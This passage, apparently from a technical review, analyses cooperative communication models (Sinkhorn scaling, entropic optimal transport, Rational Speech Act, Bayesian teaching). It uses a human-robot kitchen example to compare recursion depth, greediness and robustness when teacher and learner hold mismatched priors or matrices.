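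Mutual reasoning can even lower the index in such a case. If the third row is (0.1, 0.1), a literal teacher uses the ambiguous datum only one time in eleven, and a literal pair scores 0.955. The change multiplies a row by a constant, which doesn't affect the limit, so agents who reason about each other still score 0.833.

The quota can also spoil the code for a triangular matrix, as it did for A with r = (3/4, 1/4). With r = (0.7, 0.3) and equally likely wants, the limit is [[0.5, 0.2], [0, 0.3]]. The robot's belief in black tea after the kettle is filled is only 5/7, and the index is also 5/7. More generally, if the prior r₁ of filling the kettle is at least 1/2, the index is 1/(2r₁), which falls towards 1/2 as r₁ approaches 1. If r₁ is below 1/2, the agents cannot meet the quota and the index is 1.

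## Earlier models as truncated or greedy scaling, and how they fit human data

Few models of teaching or conversation carry mutual reasoning to its limit. Most stop after a step or two, and in some the teacher simply picks the best datum. Wang and colleagues argue that these models all approximate the same transport plan and differ mainly in the number of scaling steps and in the greediness λ. Their main examples are:

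| Model | Scaling steps | Exponent | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogical reasoning | until convergence | 1 | probabilistic |
| Cooperative inference | until convergence | 1 | probabilistic |
| Bayesian teaching | one | 1 | probabilistic |
| Machine teaching | one | none | best datum |
| Rational Speech Act (RSA) | one or two | fitted to data | probabilistic |
| Pragmatic-pedagogic value alignment | one | fitted to data | robot takes the best action |

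### What each model computes

Pedagogical reasoning, the 2014 model of Shafto and colleagues, is the same as cooperative inference when α = 1 and r is uniform. In that case, a person who wants black tea fills the kettle with probability 0.710 on matrix B.

Bayesian teaching stops after the teacher's first step, in which the teacher chooses data in proportion to the belief a literal learner would then have in the right hypothesis. On B, the corresponding probability is 0.75.

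In machine teaching, a teacher who knows how a learning algorithm works picks the best data for it. This is the best-datum teacher of the previous section, who scored higher on B with a literal learner than the limit of mutual reasoning did. So although the model's calculation approximates the Sinkhorn plan, the model doesn't necessarily communicate less well.

Pragmatic-pedagogic value alignment describes a person and a robot working towards an objective that only the person knows. The person chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(αU), where U is the best outcome the person can expect after that action. The robot uses Bayes's rule to infer the objective from the person's action, then takes the action with the highest expected utility. The person's choice is a column normalization of the table with entries exp(αU), and the robot's inference is a row normalization. The robot's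 own action has no counterpart in scaling, because it is a decision about what to do rather than an inference.

Wang and colleagues object that methods of this last kind pick the largest entry in each column of M, so several hypotheses may share a datum. On B, that rule would have the person fill the kettle for both drinks, since the largest entries, 0.9 and 0.6, are both in the top row. But a teacher who anticipates a literal learner compares what the learner would believe after each move. The learner's belief in black tea is 0.6 if the person fills the kettle and 0.2 after the other move, while the belief in milk is 0.4 and 0.8, so the teacher picks a different move for each drink.

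The objection does hold for some larger tables. One example is [[1, 1, 0], [1, 2, 2], [0, 0, 1]], whose rows normalize to (0.5, 0.5, 0), (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) and (0, 0, 1). The first datum is best for both the first and second hypotheses, so the best-datum teacher never uses the second datum and the index is 2/3. Scaling with a high λ instead gives each hypothesis its own datum, because the main diagonal has the largest product.

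How much stopping early lowers the index also depends on the matrix. After one round of mutual reasoning, the index is 0.583 on B, close to its limit of 0.588, but only 2/3 on A, far from its limit of 1.

### RSA applies its exponent at every level

Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced RSA in 2012 as a model of how speakers choose words and how listeners interpret them. In the notation used so far, with the speaker as teacher and the listener as learner, level t of the recursion is

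T_t(d | h) ∝ [L_{t−1}(h | d) · exp(−C(d))]^α

L_t(h | d) ∝ T_t(d | h) · c(h)

Here C(d) is the cost of saying d, L₀ is the literal listener, and ∝ means "proportional to". A speaker with a large α nearly always picks the most useful word.

If costs are zero, the first speaker step raises the literal listener's beliefs to the power α and normalizes the columns. EOT with λ = α begins in the same way. (The supplement by Wang and colleagues sets λ = −α, which is a slip. With α = 1, the minus sign would make a person who wants black tea go to the fridge three times in four, because the speaker would then prefer the most misleading signal.)

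The two calculations differ from the second level on. EOT raises the entries of M to the power λ once and then only rescales, so a cross ratio of ρ becomes ρ^λ and doesn't change again. In RSA, the speaker step at each level raises the cross ratio to the power α, so after t levels it is ρ raised to the power α^t. For B with α = 2, the cross ratio is 36 after one level, 1,296 after two and about 1.7 million after three.

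With equal priors and no costs, the robot's belief in black tea after seeing the kettle filled changes as follows:

| | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA, level 1 | 0.605 | 0.692 | 0.818 |
| RSA, level 2 | 0.556 | 0.707 | 0.961 |
| RSA, level 3 | 0.528 | 0.710 | 0.998 |
| RSA, limit | 0.5 | 0.710 | 1 |
| EOT with λ = α, limit | 0.610 | 0.710 | 0.857 |

Repeated RSA with α below 1 ends in beliefs that carry no information, and with α above 1 it ends here in a perfect code. EOT ends between these two extremes. So an RSA model that stops after one level is a truncated version of EOT with λ = α, as Wang and colleagues say, but a deeper one is a truncated version only if α is 1. Zaslavsky and colleagues likewise note that the transport approach covers only a single iteration of RSA, except in the special case of α = 1. The pedagogical model also has its exponent inside the recursion,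 so it matches EOT only because Shafto and colleagues fixed α at 1.

A reviewer of the paper by Wang and colleagues pointed out that RSA includes costs and the models of teaching don't, and asked which part of EOT plays their role. The expense term in the teacher's transport cost can't, because it has no effect on the plan. But when α is 1, exp(−C(d)) takes the place of r(d) in the teacher's equation, so RSA with costs is cooperative inference with r proportional to exp(−C). If going to the fridge costs 1 and filling the kettle costs 0, r is 0.269 for the fridge and 0.731 for the kettle, and in the limit the person fills the kettle 73% of the time.

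### What the recursion optimizes

Researchers had conjectured that deeper RSA reasoning always makes communication more useful, where a word's usefulness is log L(h | d) minus its cost. Zaslavsky and colleagues disproved this. They showed that each step of the recursion raises, or at least doesn't lower, the quantity

H(data given hypothesis) + α · (expected usefulness)

where the first term is the average randomness of the speaker's choices. A listener's step can only increase usefulness, but a speaker's step may trade some of it for randomness. In their simulation with three meanings and a table without zeros, expected usefulness rose with depth at α = 1.2 and fell at α = 0.9.

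They also proved that α = 1 is a critical value when there are as many words as meanings, all meanings are equally likely, all words cost the same and the table has no zeros. Below 1, the best pair of agents has a speaker who chooses words at random, while above 1 it has a separate word for each meaning. The theorem describes the best possible pair, and the cross ratios show how the recursion reaches such a pair from a particular matrix such as B.

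At α = 1, if the listener applies Bayes's rule, the objective reduces to the entropy of the words minus the entropy of the meanings. This difference is zero for every coupling with uniform r and c, so the useless pair and the perfect code score the same. The recursion still reaches a definite limit because it starts from M and preserves the cross ratios. EOT includes M in its objective as the transport cost, so it identifies that limit directly.

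In the rate–distortion version that Zaslavsky and colleagues propose, the speaker weights each word by how often the speaker already uses it. At α = 1 this weight cancels the listener's row normalization, so the recursion stops at once. Zaslavsky and colleagues also added a vague word, such as "friend", that fits every person in a picture. At α = 0.5, the RSA speaker used all the words about equally often, while the rate–distortion speaker used only "friend". Neither speaker tells the listener much, but the rate–distortion speaker uses less effort.

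*Collaborative Rational Speech Act* (Estienne, Zenou and colleagues, 2025) extends the RSA objective to conversations in which both parties have private information. In its simulated card game, one player sees the letter on each card and the other sees the number, and they take turns naming positions until they find the card marked A1. Over 500 rounds with α = 2.5, the new model guessed correctly more often than versions that did not use the earlier turns of the conversation.

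With α at or below 1, all their recursive models ended in uniform distributions. Below 1, this is the drift shown in the table above. At 1, ordinary RSA would have kept its cross ratios, but these models still became uniform because the speaker averages over what the partner might privately know, so each of the partner's possible beliefs gets a weight below one.

The gain was much smaller in 1,878 template-based conversations between a doctor and a patient. The new model found the right diagnosis in 8.5% of cases, the same as ordinary RSA, compared with 7.9% for a literal model. There is also little evidence from people for models of this kind. According to *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026), researchers had tested speakers that plan around a listener's changing beliefs only on simulated listeners, which always draw the intended inference.

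### "Some" and the number words

Goodman and Stuhlmüller used the three apples only as an illustration. In their first experiment, fifty people recruited online read short stories. In one, Laura receives three letters of a kind that almost always have checks inside. She says on the phone how many of the letters she has looked at and that some of the letters have checks inside. Participants then divided $100 among the possible numbers of checks.

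When Laura had looked at all three letters, participants bet less on three checks than on two, as the usual inference from "some" to "not all" predicts. When she had looked at only one or two letters, the difference disappeared. In a second experiment, which tested number words with fifty people, "one" had an intermediate effect when the speaker had seen two of the three letters, with people betting more on one check than on three, but not significantly more than on two. These results count against the idea that listeners apply a fixed rule to the words regardless of what the speaker knows.

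A one-level RSA model fitted the average bets with a correlation of 0.96. Its two free parameters were α = 3.4 and a base rate of 0.62, the chance that any one object has the property. The fit used only trials in which participants believed that the speaker knew as much, or as little, as the story implied. With all trials included and each participant's own prior beliefs in place of the base rate, the correlation was 0.95 for the averages, and the median correlation for individuals was 0.75.

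Wang and colleagues compared this one-step model with the full EOT limit for a speaker who has seen all three objects. They kept the base rate of 0.62 and λ of 3.4 for the one-step model. For EOT, they used a base rate of 0.82, and λ has no effect on this table. They conclude that both models capture the inference from "some" to "not all".

The two models reach this result differently. With the fitted values, the one-step listener who hears "some" gives one, two and three objects probabilities of 0.38, 0.62 and 0.01. Three is unlikely because a speaker with a high α would have said "all". In the EOT limit with equally likely words, the probabilities are 0.16, 0.73 and 0.11. They are determined by each word's quota, which requires "some" and "all" to be used equally often when at least one object has the property. At a base rate of 0.82, all three objects have it on 55% of those occasions,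 so "all" covers 50% and "some" covers the remaining 5%. At base rates below about 0.79, "all" covers every occasion on which all three have it, and the listener who hears "some" rules out three completely.

This comparison is weak evidence for either model. The one-step parameters had to fit nine combinations of word and speaker knowledge across two experiments, while the EOT base rate had to fit only the cases with a fully informed speaker. The base rate also doesn't need to be a free parameter, because Goodman and Stuhlmüller asked participants beforehand how many objects they expected to have the property. Those answers could show whether 0.62 or 0.82 is closer to what people believed.

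For number words, the EOT limit scored 1 and the one-step model 0.5, and Wang and colleagues describe the EOT result as more consistent with human behavior. Here they set the exponent λ to 1 for both. The one-step model scores 0.5 if every number word, including "zero", literally means "at least" that many and both agents reason through one level. With the exponent of 3.4 that fitted people's bets, the same one-level pair scores 0.74. Much of the apparent advantage of full recursion therefore comes from giving the one-step speaker an exponent below the fitted value.

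### Rectangles

In Shafto and colleagues' rectangle game, 29 of the 73 students picked two points themselves and learned whether each was inside the rectangle. Unlike the 44 who believed a teacher had chosen their points, they showed no tendency to draw rectangles with the points in the corners. When teachers marked points outside the rectangle, 97% of these points, adjusted for area, fell in the zone nearest its edge.

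The experiment was a test of purposeful choice against random choice, and it settled that question clearly. Depth is harder to judge from it, because a teacher who reasons only one step ahead also favors corners. A one-dimensional version shows why. Suppose there are five squares in a row, each hypothesis is a stretch of at least two neighboring squares, and the teacher marks two squares inside the stretch. To teach the middle three squares, the teacher can mark the two ends, which fit four possible stretches, or two neighbors, which fit six. With α = 1, the three kinds of teacher mark the ends with these probabilities:

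| Teacher | Probability of marking the two ends |
|---|---|
| Random choice among true examples | 0.33 |
| One step ahead of a literal learner | 0.43 |
| Full mutual reasoning | 1 |

The last value is 1 because the table is triangular. Each pair of squares fits one stretch exactly, and every other stretch it fits is longer.

With α fixed at 1, then, a strong preference for corners is evidence for more than one step. But a one-step teacher with an exponent of 7 would also mark the ends nine times in ten. Shafto and colleagues didn't fit the exponent, which makes their model's good results more impressive, but they also didn't compare the model with a one-step model that had a free exponent. They report good fits in two more experiments, on prototype concepts and causal structures.

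### How many levels people use

Goodman and Stuhlmüller take their model's good fit as a sign that limited recursion is psychologically realistic, but they did not test deeper models and leave that comparison to future work. Most RSA applications also assume one or two levels. *A Cognitively Grounded Bayesian Framework for Misinformation Susceptibility* (2026) caps the depth at two based on an assumption about human cognition, and does not measure the depth people use.

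The most direct evidence comes from a game that Adam Vogel and colleagues ran online in 2014. Participants saw three faces, one with a moustache, one with glasses and a moustache, and one with a hat and glasses. They then guessed which face a speaker meant by a single word:

| | moustache only | glasses and moustache | hat and glasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| "moustache" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "glasses" | 0 | 1 | 1 |
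| "hat" | 0 | 0 | 1 |

This table is triangular, so with equal priors full mutual reasoning gives each face its own word. A listener who hears "glasses" should then be certain of the face with glasses and a moustache. But with α = 1, a listener who reasons through one level gives that face a probability of only 0.60, and one who reasons through two levels gives it 0.69.

Zaslavsky and colleagues compared people's answers with the models at each depth. The fit improved over the first few levels and then got worse. The best RSA model had one level and α = 0.9 (correlation 0.98), while the best rate–distortion model had five levels and α = 1.2 (correlation 0.97). People's average answers were therefore well short of the limit, but the best-fitting number of levels depends heavily on the choice of recursion.

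Averages also hide differences between people. If a fifth of participants reasoned to the limit and the rest took words literally, the average belief after "glasses" would be 0.2 · 1 + 0.8 · 0.5 = 0.60, the same as if everyone had reasoned through one level. Telling these cases apart requires several answers from each person.

The word "moustache" offers a better test, because greater greediness can't produce the same effect as deeper reasoning there. At the first level, a speaker who means the face with glasses and a moustache finds "glasses" and "moustache" equally useful, since a literal listener would give that face a probability of 1/2 after hearing either word. This speaker says "moustache" half the time whatever α is, so a one-level listener who hears it assigns probability 2/3 to the face with only a moustache. A person with equal priors who is consistently more confident than that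 must be reasoning through at least two levels.

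## What happens when teacher and learner start from different priors or matrices

So far both agents have used the same M, r and c. Suppose instead that each has their own version, believes that the other shares it, and reasons to the limit alone. The teacher picks one datum using one limit, and the learner interprets it using the other. The cooperative index still measures the result, with T from the teacher's limit and L from the learner's. (Agents who know that their common ground is incomplete need different models, and disagreements that last over many rounds of teaching behave differently.)

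### A robot with a different prior

Suppose the matrix is B and r is uniform. The person in the untidy kitchen assumes that the robot finds black tea and milk equally likely, but the robot's prior is c = (0.6, 0.4). The robot's coupling is [[0.4, 0.1], [0.2, 0.3]], whose rows sum to r, whose columns sum to c, and whose cross ratio is 6, the same as B's. The robot therefore assigns black tea a probability of 0.8 after the kettle and 0.4 after the fridge, while the person expects it to assign 0.710 and 0.290.

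A person who wants black tea fills the kettle with probability 0.710, so the robot gives the right answer an average probability of 0.710 · 0.8 + 0.290 · 0.4 = 0.684. For milk the figure is 0.290 · 0.2 + 0.710 · 0.6 = 0.484. A larger mismatch widens the gap:

| Robot's prior for black tea | Success, black tea | Success, milk | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.588 | 0.588 | 0.588 |
| 0.6 | 0.684 | 0.484 | 0.584 |
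| 0.75 | 0.813 | 0.313 | 0.563 |

The index hardly changes because the gain on one drink nearly cancels the loss on the other. A prior of 0.4 for black tea would give the same index as 0.6, so the index peaks at 0.5. Near that peak, it falls only with the square of the mismatch, while the loss for people who want milk grows in direct proportion to the mismatch.

The robot's actions can change more abruptly than its beliefs. If it always makes the drink it considers more probable, a prior of 0.6 for black tea does no harm, and it still makes the right drink 71% of the time. Once that prior passes about 0.68, the robot considers black tea more probable even after a trip to the fridge, so it makes black tea every time, although the index is still about 0.575.

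If both agents used the prior (0.6, 0.4), they would score 0.583, slightly less than the mismatched pair. The disagreement itself is therefore not what lowers the index here, and telling the person about the robot's prior would not raise it.

### Continuity, and when it applies

Sinkhorn (1972), in *Continuous dependence on A in the D1AD2 theorems*, proved that the limit of row and column normalization depends continuously on the matrix, whenever the limit exists. Wang and colleagues extend this result to the priors. If (M, r, c) and nearby triples all have limits, the limits of those triples approach the limit of (M, r, c) as the triples approach (M, r, c). They conclude that cooperative plans are robust to deviations from common ground, and that agents who estimate the common ground from experience will settle on stable plans as their samples grow.

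Wang and colleagues' proof for a change in r starts from the old limit P. Moving a little probability from one row to another within a single column gives P the new row totals, so the altered table needs no further scaling. Sinkhorn's theorem implies that scaling P itself to the new totals gives a table close to the altered one. Finally, they replace P with M, arguing that the two have the same cross ratios and so the same limit.

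That last step fails if a positive entry of M has become zero in P. For example, matrix A and its limit under equal priors no longer share a limit once the row sums change to (0.51, 0.49). The conclusion still holds in this case, because A has a limit for those totals, [[0.5, 0.01], [0, 0.49]], which is close to the old one. When only the priors change, a different argument covers such cases, because the set of couplings that keep M's zeros shifts continuously with r and c, and the limit is the only minimizer of D(P‖M) on that set.

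The theorem requires both limits to exist, and they may not when M contains zeros. The table of apples, for example, has a coupling only if "none" and 0 red have equal priors. If the speaker and listener agree on r but differ at all on how often no apple is red, at least one of the limits does not exist. They may still understand each other, since "none" remains unambiguous. Agents who estimate M from experience face the same problem. *On Sinkhorn's Algorithm and Choice Modeling* (2023) describes failures of the standard algorithm to converge as "not uncommon" when data are very sparse and contain measurement errors, and offers a regularized version that always converges.

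### Correcting a plan without starting again

Continuity alone doesn't show how much a small disagreement changes the plan, but for positive matrices the plan is also infinitely differentiable. Luise, Rudi and colleagues (2018) proved this for r and c in *Differential Properties of Sinkhorn Approximation for Learning with Wasserstein Distance*, and Wang and colleagues proved it for M. Both proofs use the row and column factors that turn the matrix into the plan. The logarithms of these factors minimize a strictly convex function once one of them is fixed, so by the implicit function theorem they vary smoothly with the inputs.

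The supplement extends the result to matrices with zeros, provided that the zeros stay in place and every positive entry remains positive in the limit. The extension does not cover matrix A with equal priors, because its top-right entry converges to zero.

Smoothness lets an agent who discovers a disagreement adjust the old plan. Suppose the priors change by small amounts δr and δc, and each entry of M changes by a small fraction m(d, h) of itself. Each entry of the plan then changes by approximately

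P(d, h) · [λ · m(d, h) + a(d) + b(h)]

where a and b are corrections to the rows and columns. They have to make the row sums change by δr and the column sums by δc, which gives the linear equations

r(d) · a(d) + [sum over h of P(d, h) · b(h)] = δr(d) − λ · [sum over h of P(d, h) · m(d, h)]

c(h) · b(h) + [sum over d of P(d, h) · a(d)] = δc(h) − λ · [sum over d of P(d, h) · m(d, h)]

One equation is redundant, so the agent can set one correction to zero and solve for the rest. Everything on the left-hand side of the equations comes from the old plan.

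In the kitchen, the person's coupling is [[0.355, 0.145], [0.145, 0.355]]. If the person learns that the robot's prior is (0.6, 0.4), then δc = (0.1, −0.1), and the equations give [[0.405, 0.095], [0.195, 0.305]]. The exact plan is [[0.4, 0.1], [0.2, 0.3]], so one linear step removes about 90% of the error. The method is only safe for small changes, because the same step would produce a negative probability if the robot's prior for black tea were above about 0.79.

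(The supplement prints the formulas for r and c with a minus sign, which would make a row's total fall when its prior rises. The sign should be plus.)

Eisenberger, Toker and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Framework for Implicit Sinkhorn Differentiation*, use the same kind of linear system to train neural networks that contain a Sinkhorn step. The usual alternative, differentiating through every normalization, takes time and memory in proportion to the number of rounds. Solving the linear system takes the same time and memory however many rounds the scaling took. They also bound the error in the gradient when the scaling stops early.

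For a positive matrix, relative errors matter more than absolute ones. In a 2×2 matrix with uniform priors and λ = 1, raising one entry by 1% changes the cross ratio by about 1%. The diagonal entry p of the Sinkhorn limit then changes by about p(1 − p)/2 percentage points, which is at most about an eighth of a point.

General guarantees are much weaker. The main theorem of *Quantitative Uniform Stability of the Iterative Proportional Fitting Procedure* bounds the difference between two plans by a constant times the difference between their priors. The bound holds after every normalization, so it also covers agents who stop early. But the constant contains e raised to 17 times the largest absolute cost. For B, the constant is more than 2,000 even with the most favorable choice of equivalent costs. In the example above, the absolute differences between the two agents' plans add up to 0.2, the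 same as for their priors. The paper describes its constants as far from sharp. If M has a zero, the cost is infinite and the theorem gives no bound.

### A zero mistaken for a small number

Any error in a zero entry is infinitely large in relative terms. Wang and colleagues give an example in which the teacher has the correct matrix

[[1, 5, 0], [0, 1, 6], [0, 0, 1]]

The teacher's matrix is triangular, so with equal priors Sinkhorn scaling takes it to the identity matrix, and a teacher and learner who share the matrix have an index of 1. Here the learner's matrix is the same except for an error ε in the bottom-left corner, where the teacher's has a zero. For ε = 0.1, the index falls to 0.41.

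The positive diagonals explain the size of this loss. The correct matrix has only the main diagonal, with product 1. The learner's matrix has a second one, which runs through the 5, the 6 and the ε and has product 30ε. The learner's limit is therefore a weighted average of two permutation matrices. It has θ in the three places on the main diagonal and 1 − θ in the three places on the other. Scaling preserves the ratio of the two products, so

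(1 − θ)³ / θ³ = 30ε, and hence θ = 1 / (1 + ∛(30ε))

The teacher always uses the main diagonal, so the index is θ. (The supplement prints 0.51 for the off-diagonal entries at ε = 0.1, but they are 0.59.) When ε is small, the loss 1 − θ is close to the cube root of 30ε:

| Error ε | Index | Loss divided by ε |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.410 | 5.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.599 | 40 |
| 0.001 | 0.763 | 237 |
| 0.0001 | 0.874 | 1,260 |
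| 0.000001 | 0.970 | about 30,000 |

The index approaches 1 as the error vanishes, as continuity requires. But the last column grows without limit, so the loss is not bounded by any constant times ε. This means the map from matrices to limits is not *Lipschitz*. Wang, Paranamana and Shafto state this in their 2019 paper and credit Yue Yu with the counterexamples. To keep the index above 0.95 in this example, the learner would have to know the zero to within about 0.000005.

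Some misjudged zeros do less damage. In [[1, 1, 0], [0, 1, 1], [1, 0, 1]], replacing the top-right zero with 0.1 changes each entry of the limit by at most 0.044, and replacing it with 0.5 changes each by at most 0.155. Wang, Paranamana and Shafto prove that, for this pattern of zeros, the change is at most a constant times the error. The size of the change depends on the diagonal that the error creates. In this example, only one of the diagonal's three entries has to grow from zero, because the other two are already positive in the old limit. In the triangular example, all three have to grow from zero. In general, if an error ε creates a single new positive diagonal and k of its entries are zero in the old limit, the change in the limit is proportional to the k-th root of ε.

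A small error therefore lowers the index more when the chain is long. Suppose each of ten data fits its own hypothesis and the next one equally well, except the last, which fits only its own. The matrix is triangular and has an index of 1. If the learner's matrix also has a small entry ε = 10⁻⁶ for the last datum and the first hypothesis, the index falls to 1 / (1 + ε^(1/10)), or about 0.80. The identity matrix also has an index of 1, but changing one of its zeros to a small positive number doesn't affect its limit, because this creates no new diagonal. Two matrices with a perfect index can thus differ greatly in how sensitive they are to error.

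The same reasoning qualifies the earlier result that, with uniform priors, the size of an entry on no positive diagonal does not matter. In matrix A, the robot could put the top-right entry at 100 instead of 1 and still reach the perfect code. If it mistakes only the zero for 0.01, the index falls to 0.909. If it makes both errors, its matrix is [[1, 100], [0.01, 1]], the cross ratio is 1, and the index is 0.5, no better than guessing. Similarly, the 5 and the 6 in the larger example do not affect the teacher's plan, but they multiply the learner's error by 30.

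Much of the damage comes from losing the zero rather than from the agents' disagreement about it. If both agents had the error of 0.1, they would score 0.52, compared with 0.41 when only the learner has it. With an error of 0.001, they would score lower if both had it (0.64) than if only the learner did (0.76), because a teacher with the correct matrix still uses the perfect code.

### Greedy agents can agree completely or not at all

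Because greediness raises cross ratios to the power λ, it does the same to the ratio between the two agents' cross ratios. Wang and colleagues conclude that a large λ amplifies deviations in common ground and makes communication less effective. Whether it does depends on which diagonals lead. In the triangular example the learner's second diagonal has product (30ε)^λ, and the index is 1 / (1 + (30ε)^(λ/3)):

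| λ | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.1 | 0.410 | 0.325 | 0.138 | 0.025 |
| ε = 0.01 | 0.599 | 0.691 | 0.882 | 0.982 |

(The supplement gives 0.25 instead of 0.325 for λ = 2.) If ε is above 1/30, the false diagonal has the larger product and the learner moves towards the wrong code. If ε is below 1/30, both agents have the same leading diagonal and greediness corrects the error. The same happens with two agents whose cross ratios are 6 and 4. The gap between their diagonal entries grows from 0.043 at λ = 1 to 0.057 at λ = 2, then falls to 0.019 at λ = 5 and keeps shrinking.

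Mismatched starting matrices are most dangerous when two diagonals nearly tie. Suppose the teacher starts from [[1.1, 1], [1, 1]] and the learner from [[1, 1.1], [1, 1]]. Their leading diagonals differ, although no entry differs by more than 0.1. At λ = 1 the data are almost uninformative for both, and the index is 0.4997. It falls to 0.47 at λ = 10, 0.23 at λ = 40 and 0.02 at λ = 100. If both started from the same matrix, whichever of the two it was, the index would be 0.98 at λ = 100.

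This example also contradicts a claim in the supplement. Wang and colleagues write that, at λ = 1, the index of two such agents is at least the reciprocal of the number of positive diagonals, which would be 1/2 here. Their triangular example, at 0.41, also falls below 1/2.

For any fixed λ, the harm disappears as the two matrices approach each other. But if their leading diagonals differ completely, the index goes to zero as λ grows, however close the matrices are. The plan in the limit of infinite λ is therefore not a continuous function of M.

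In practice, a small disagreement matters only when λ is large enough. Luise and colleagues draw on earlier work showing that the plan approaches the minimum-cost plan exponentially fast as λ grows, and *An explicit analysis of the entropic penalty in linear programming* (Weed, 2018) gives explicit constants for any λ. In the 2×2 case with uniform priors, the probability off the leading diagonal is 1 / (1 + ρ^(λ/2)), where ρ is the cross ratio with the leading diagonal in the numerator. This probability becomes small only when λ is well above 2/log ρ, which is about 21 for ρ = 1.1 and 1.1 for ρ = 6. When ρ is close to 1, small disagreements therefore have little effect at moderate λ, but the agents also communicate little.

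Greediness also increases the loss from a prior mismatch. With B and the robot's prior of (0.6, 0.4), the average loss at λ = 1 was 0.004. As λ grows without limit, the person's plan becomes a perfect code and the robot's beliefs approach [[1, 0], [0.2, 0.8]], so the index approaches 0.9 instead of 1.

*Stability of Quadratically Regularized Optimal Transport* (González-Sanz and Nutz, 2026) studies a version of the problem that replaces the entropy term with a quadratic penalty, which gives plans with many exact zeros. It bounds how far the plan can move when the priors, the costs or the strength of the penalty change. For quadratic costs, it also bounds changes in which entries are positive. The zeros mean a teacher could rule out some data without extreme greediness. But the resulting plan is not a rescaling of M, so it would no longer follow from the two agents' use of Bayes's rule.

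### Simulations with random matrices

Wang and colleagues tested robustness on randomly generated matrices, comparing full scaling with a one-step approximation. In the main experiments, λ was 1 and the prior over data was uniform. They drew the matrix and the prior over hypotheses from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random probabilities. They set its parameter to 0.1, which makes the entries very uneven, with more than half below a hundredth of the average. They then changed one agent's matrix by adding a multiple of its largest entry to each of a random 3% of the entries. Each plotted point used a million samples.

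For 100×100 matrices, they increased the multiple from 0 to 1 and found that the one-step pair lost more of its index than the fully scaled pair. They then held the multiple at 1 and varied the size from 25×25 to 400×400. Full scaling was more likely to beat one step when the matrices were larger, and its advantage was greater with the errors than without them. The errors also changed the fully scaled plans much less than the one-step plans. Rectangular matrices with 50 columns and 10 to 200 rows gave similar results.

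These errors are severe. In a 100×100 matrix, they raise 300 entries by the value of the largest, which typically adds more than the sum of all the original entries, so it is informative that full scaling held up better. But "robust" here is relative to a one-step approximation at the same λ. Because communication gets harder as the matrix grows, Wang and colleagues also divide the index by 1/n, the score for guessing. A teacher and learner can do better than both the one-step approximation and guessing and still misunderstand each other most of the time.

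In the triangular example, by contrast, the learner's error can make full reasoning worse than pairing a literal learner with a teacher who anticipates one. On the correct matrix, the fully reasoning pair scores 1 and the pair with the literal learner scores 0.611. When the learner has the 0.1 error, the scores fall to 0.41 and 0.595. Full reasoning is better in this example only if the error is below about 0.009.

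The simulations could not show this because a Dirichlet distribution produces no exact zeros. The smoothness theorem therefore applies to all their matrices, and none can score 1. The simulations did not test the matrices for which the theory predicts perfect communication and for which a small error can do the most harm.

To test the effect of greediness, Wang and colleagues varied λ from 0.1 to 40, using 50×50 matrices with 30% of the entries changed by 0.3 times the largest entry. The gap between pairs with and without errors widened as λ grew. It widened more when the original entries were nearly equal, as one would expect if errors cause harm by changing which diagonal is the leading one.

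They also report that both full scaling and the one-step approximation are much more sensitive to errors in the matrix than to errors in the prior. But the matrix test was more demanding. It changed 3% of the entries by the full value of the largest entry, while the prior test changed 7% of the prior's entries with a magnitude of only 0.15. For a 100×100 matrix, that is 300 large changes against seven small ones, so the result doesn't show that a pair can disagree about priors more safely than about M.

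Wang and colleagues tested the linear correction in a separate simulation with 100,000 samples, 50 rows and between 2 and 200 columns. They measured how far three estimates were from the exact new plan: the old plan unchanged, the old plan with the linear correction, and one step of scaling on the new matrix. When they changed 3% of the matrix entries by half the largest entry, they found the correction "remarkably effective". When they added 10% to the first row total and took the same amount from the second, it helped only modestly. The correction also requires the agent to know what has changed. A teacher who sees only that a learner has misunderstood would first have to work out whether the prior or the matrix was the cause.

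Real disagreements are also unlikely to be random. If a robot overestimates how well every action fits one goal, it multiplies a whole column by a constant, which does no harm at the limit, but wrongly believing that one action is possible for one goal may create a new diagonal and do a lot of harm. Random errors mix these cases, and the index then averages over all the hypotheses. In the kitchen example, that average fell by less than 0.005 even though the success rate for milk fell by more than 0.1.

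## Models that drop the assumption of full common ground

The mismatched agents of the previous section don't consider that their partner may start from something different. Three later models, all from Patrick Shafto's group, relax the assumption of full common ground in different ways. In the first, the agents share only a range of possible plans. In the second, a learner treats the priors as approximate. In the third, an observer infers the costs behind someone's behavior.

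### A shared range of plans

Hao, Jhaveri and Shafto (2023), in *Common Ground in Cooperative Communication*, replace the shared M, r and c with a pair of sets. One set holds the joint tables that the teacher might use, all with column sums c. The other holds the tables that the learner might use, all with row sums r. The smaller the sets, the stronger the common ground. The agents pick a table P_T from the teacher's set and a table P_L from the learner's so as to minimize

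D(P_T‖P_L) + (ε − 1) · D(P_T‖r ⊗ c) + δ · D(r_T‖r)

Here r ⊗ c is the independent plan, r_T is how often the teacher actually uses each datum, and ε and δ are non-negative weights. The first term penalizes disagreement, and the last penalizes departures from r. The middle term penalizes informative teaching if ε is above 1 and rewards it if ε is below 1.

In the untidy kitchen with equal priors, let t be the probability of the matching signal, meaning the kettle for black tea and the fridge for milk. Suppose the person's set contains the tables with t between 0.6 and 0.8, and the robot's set contains those with t between 0.7 and 0.9. At ε = 1, the agents can share any value from 0.7 to 0.8 with zero loss, so the objective does not determine which one. At ε = 0.5, both agents choose 0.8, the most informative value they share. At ε = 2, the person chooses about 0.604 and the robot 0.7, giving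 up some agreement to be less informative. If the ranges don't overlap, with 0.6 to 0.7 for the person and 0.8 to 0.9 for the robot, then at ε = 1 the agents choose the closest endpoints, 0.7 and 0.8, and the cooperative index is 0.62.

The agents no longer need identical tables, but each must know both ranges and both weights, and they must arrive at the same solution. Hao and colleagues treat how agents acquire this common ground as a separate, prior problem. Mismatched beliefs therefore remain a concern, because two agents can be wrong about each other's ranges just as they can be wrong about M.

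Ties are a further difficulty. Suppose the agents know only the priors, so that the sets contain every table with the right totals. The learner's best reply to any P_T is to apply Bayes's rule to it, and the objective reduces to

(ε + δ) · D(r_T‖r) − (1 − ε) · I(P_T)

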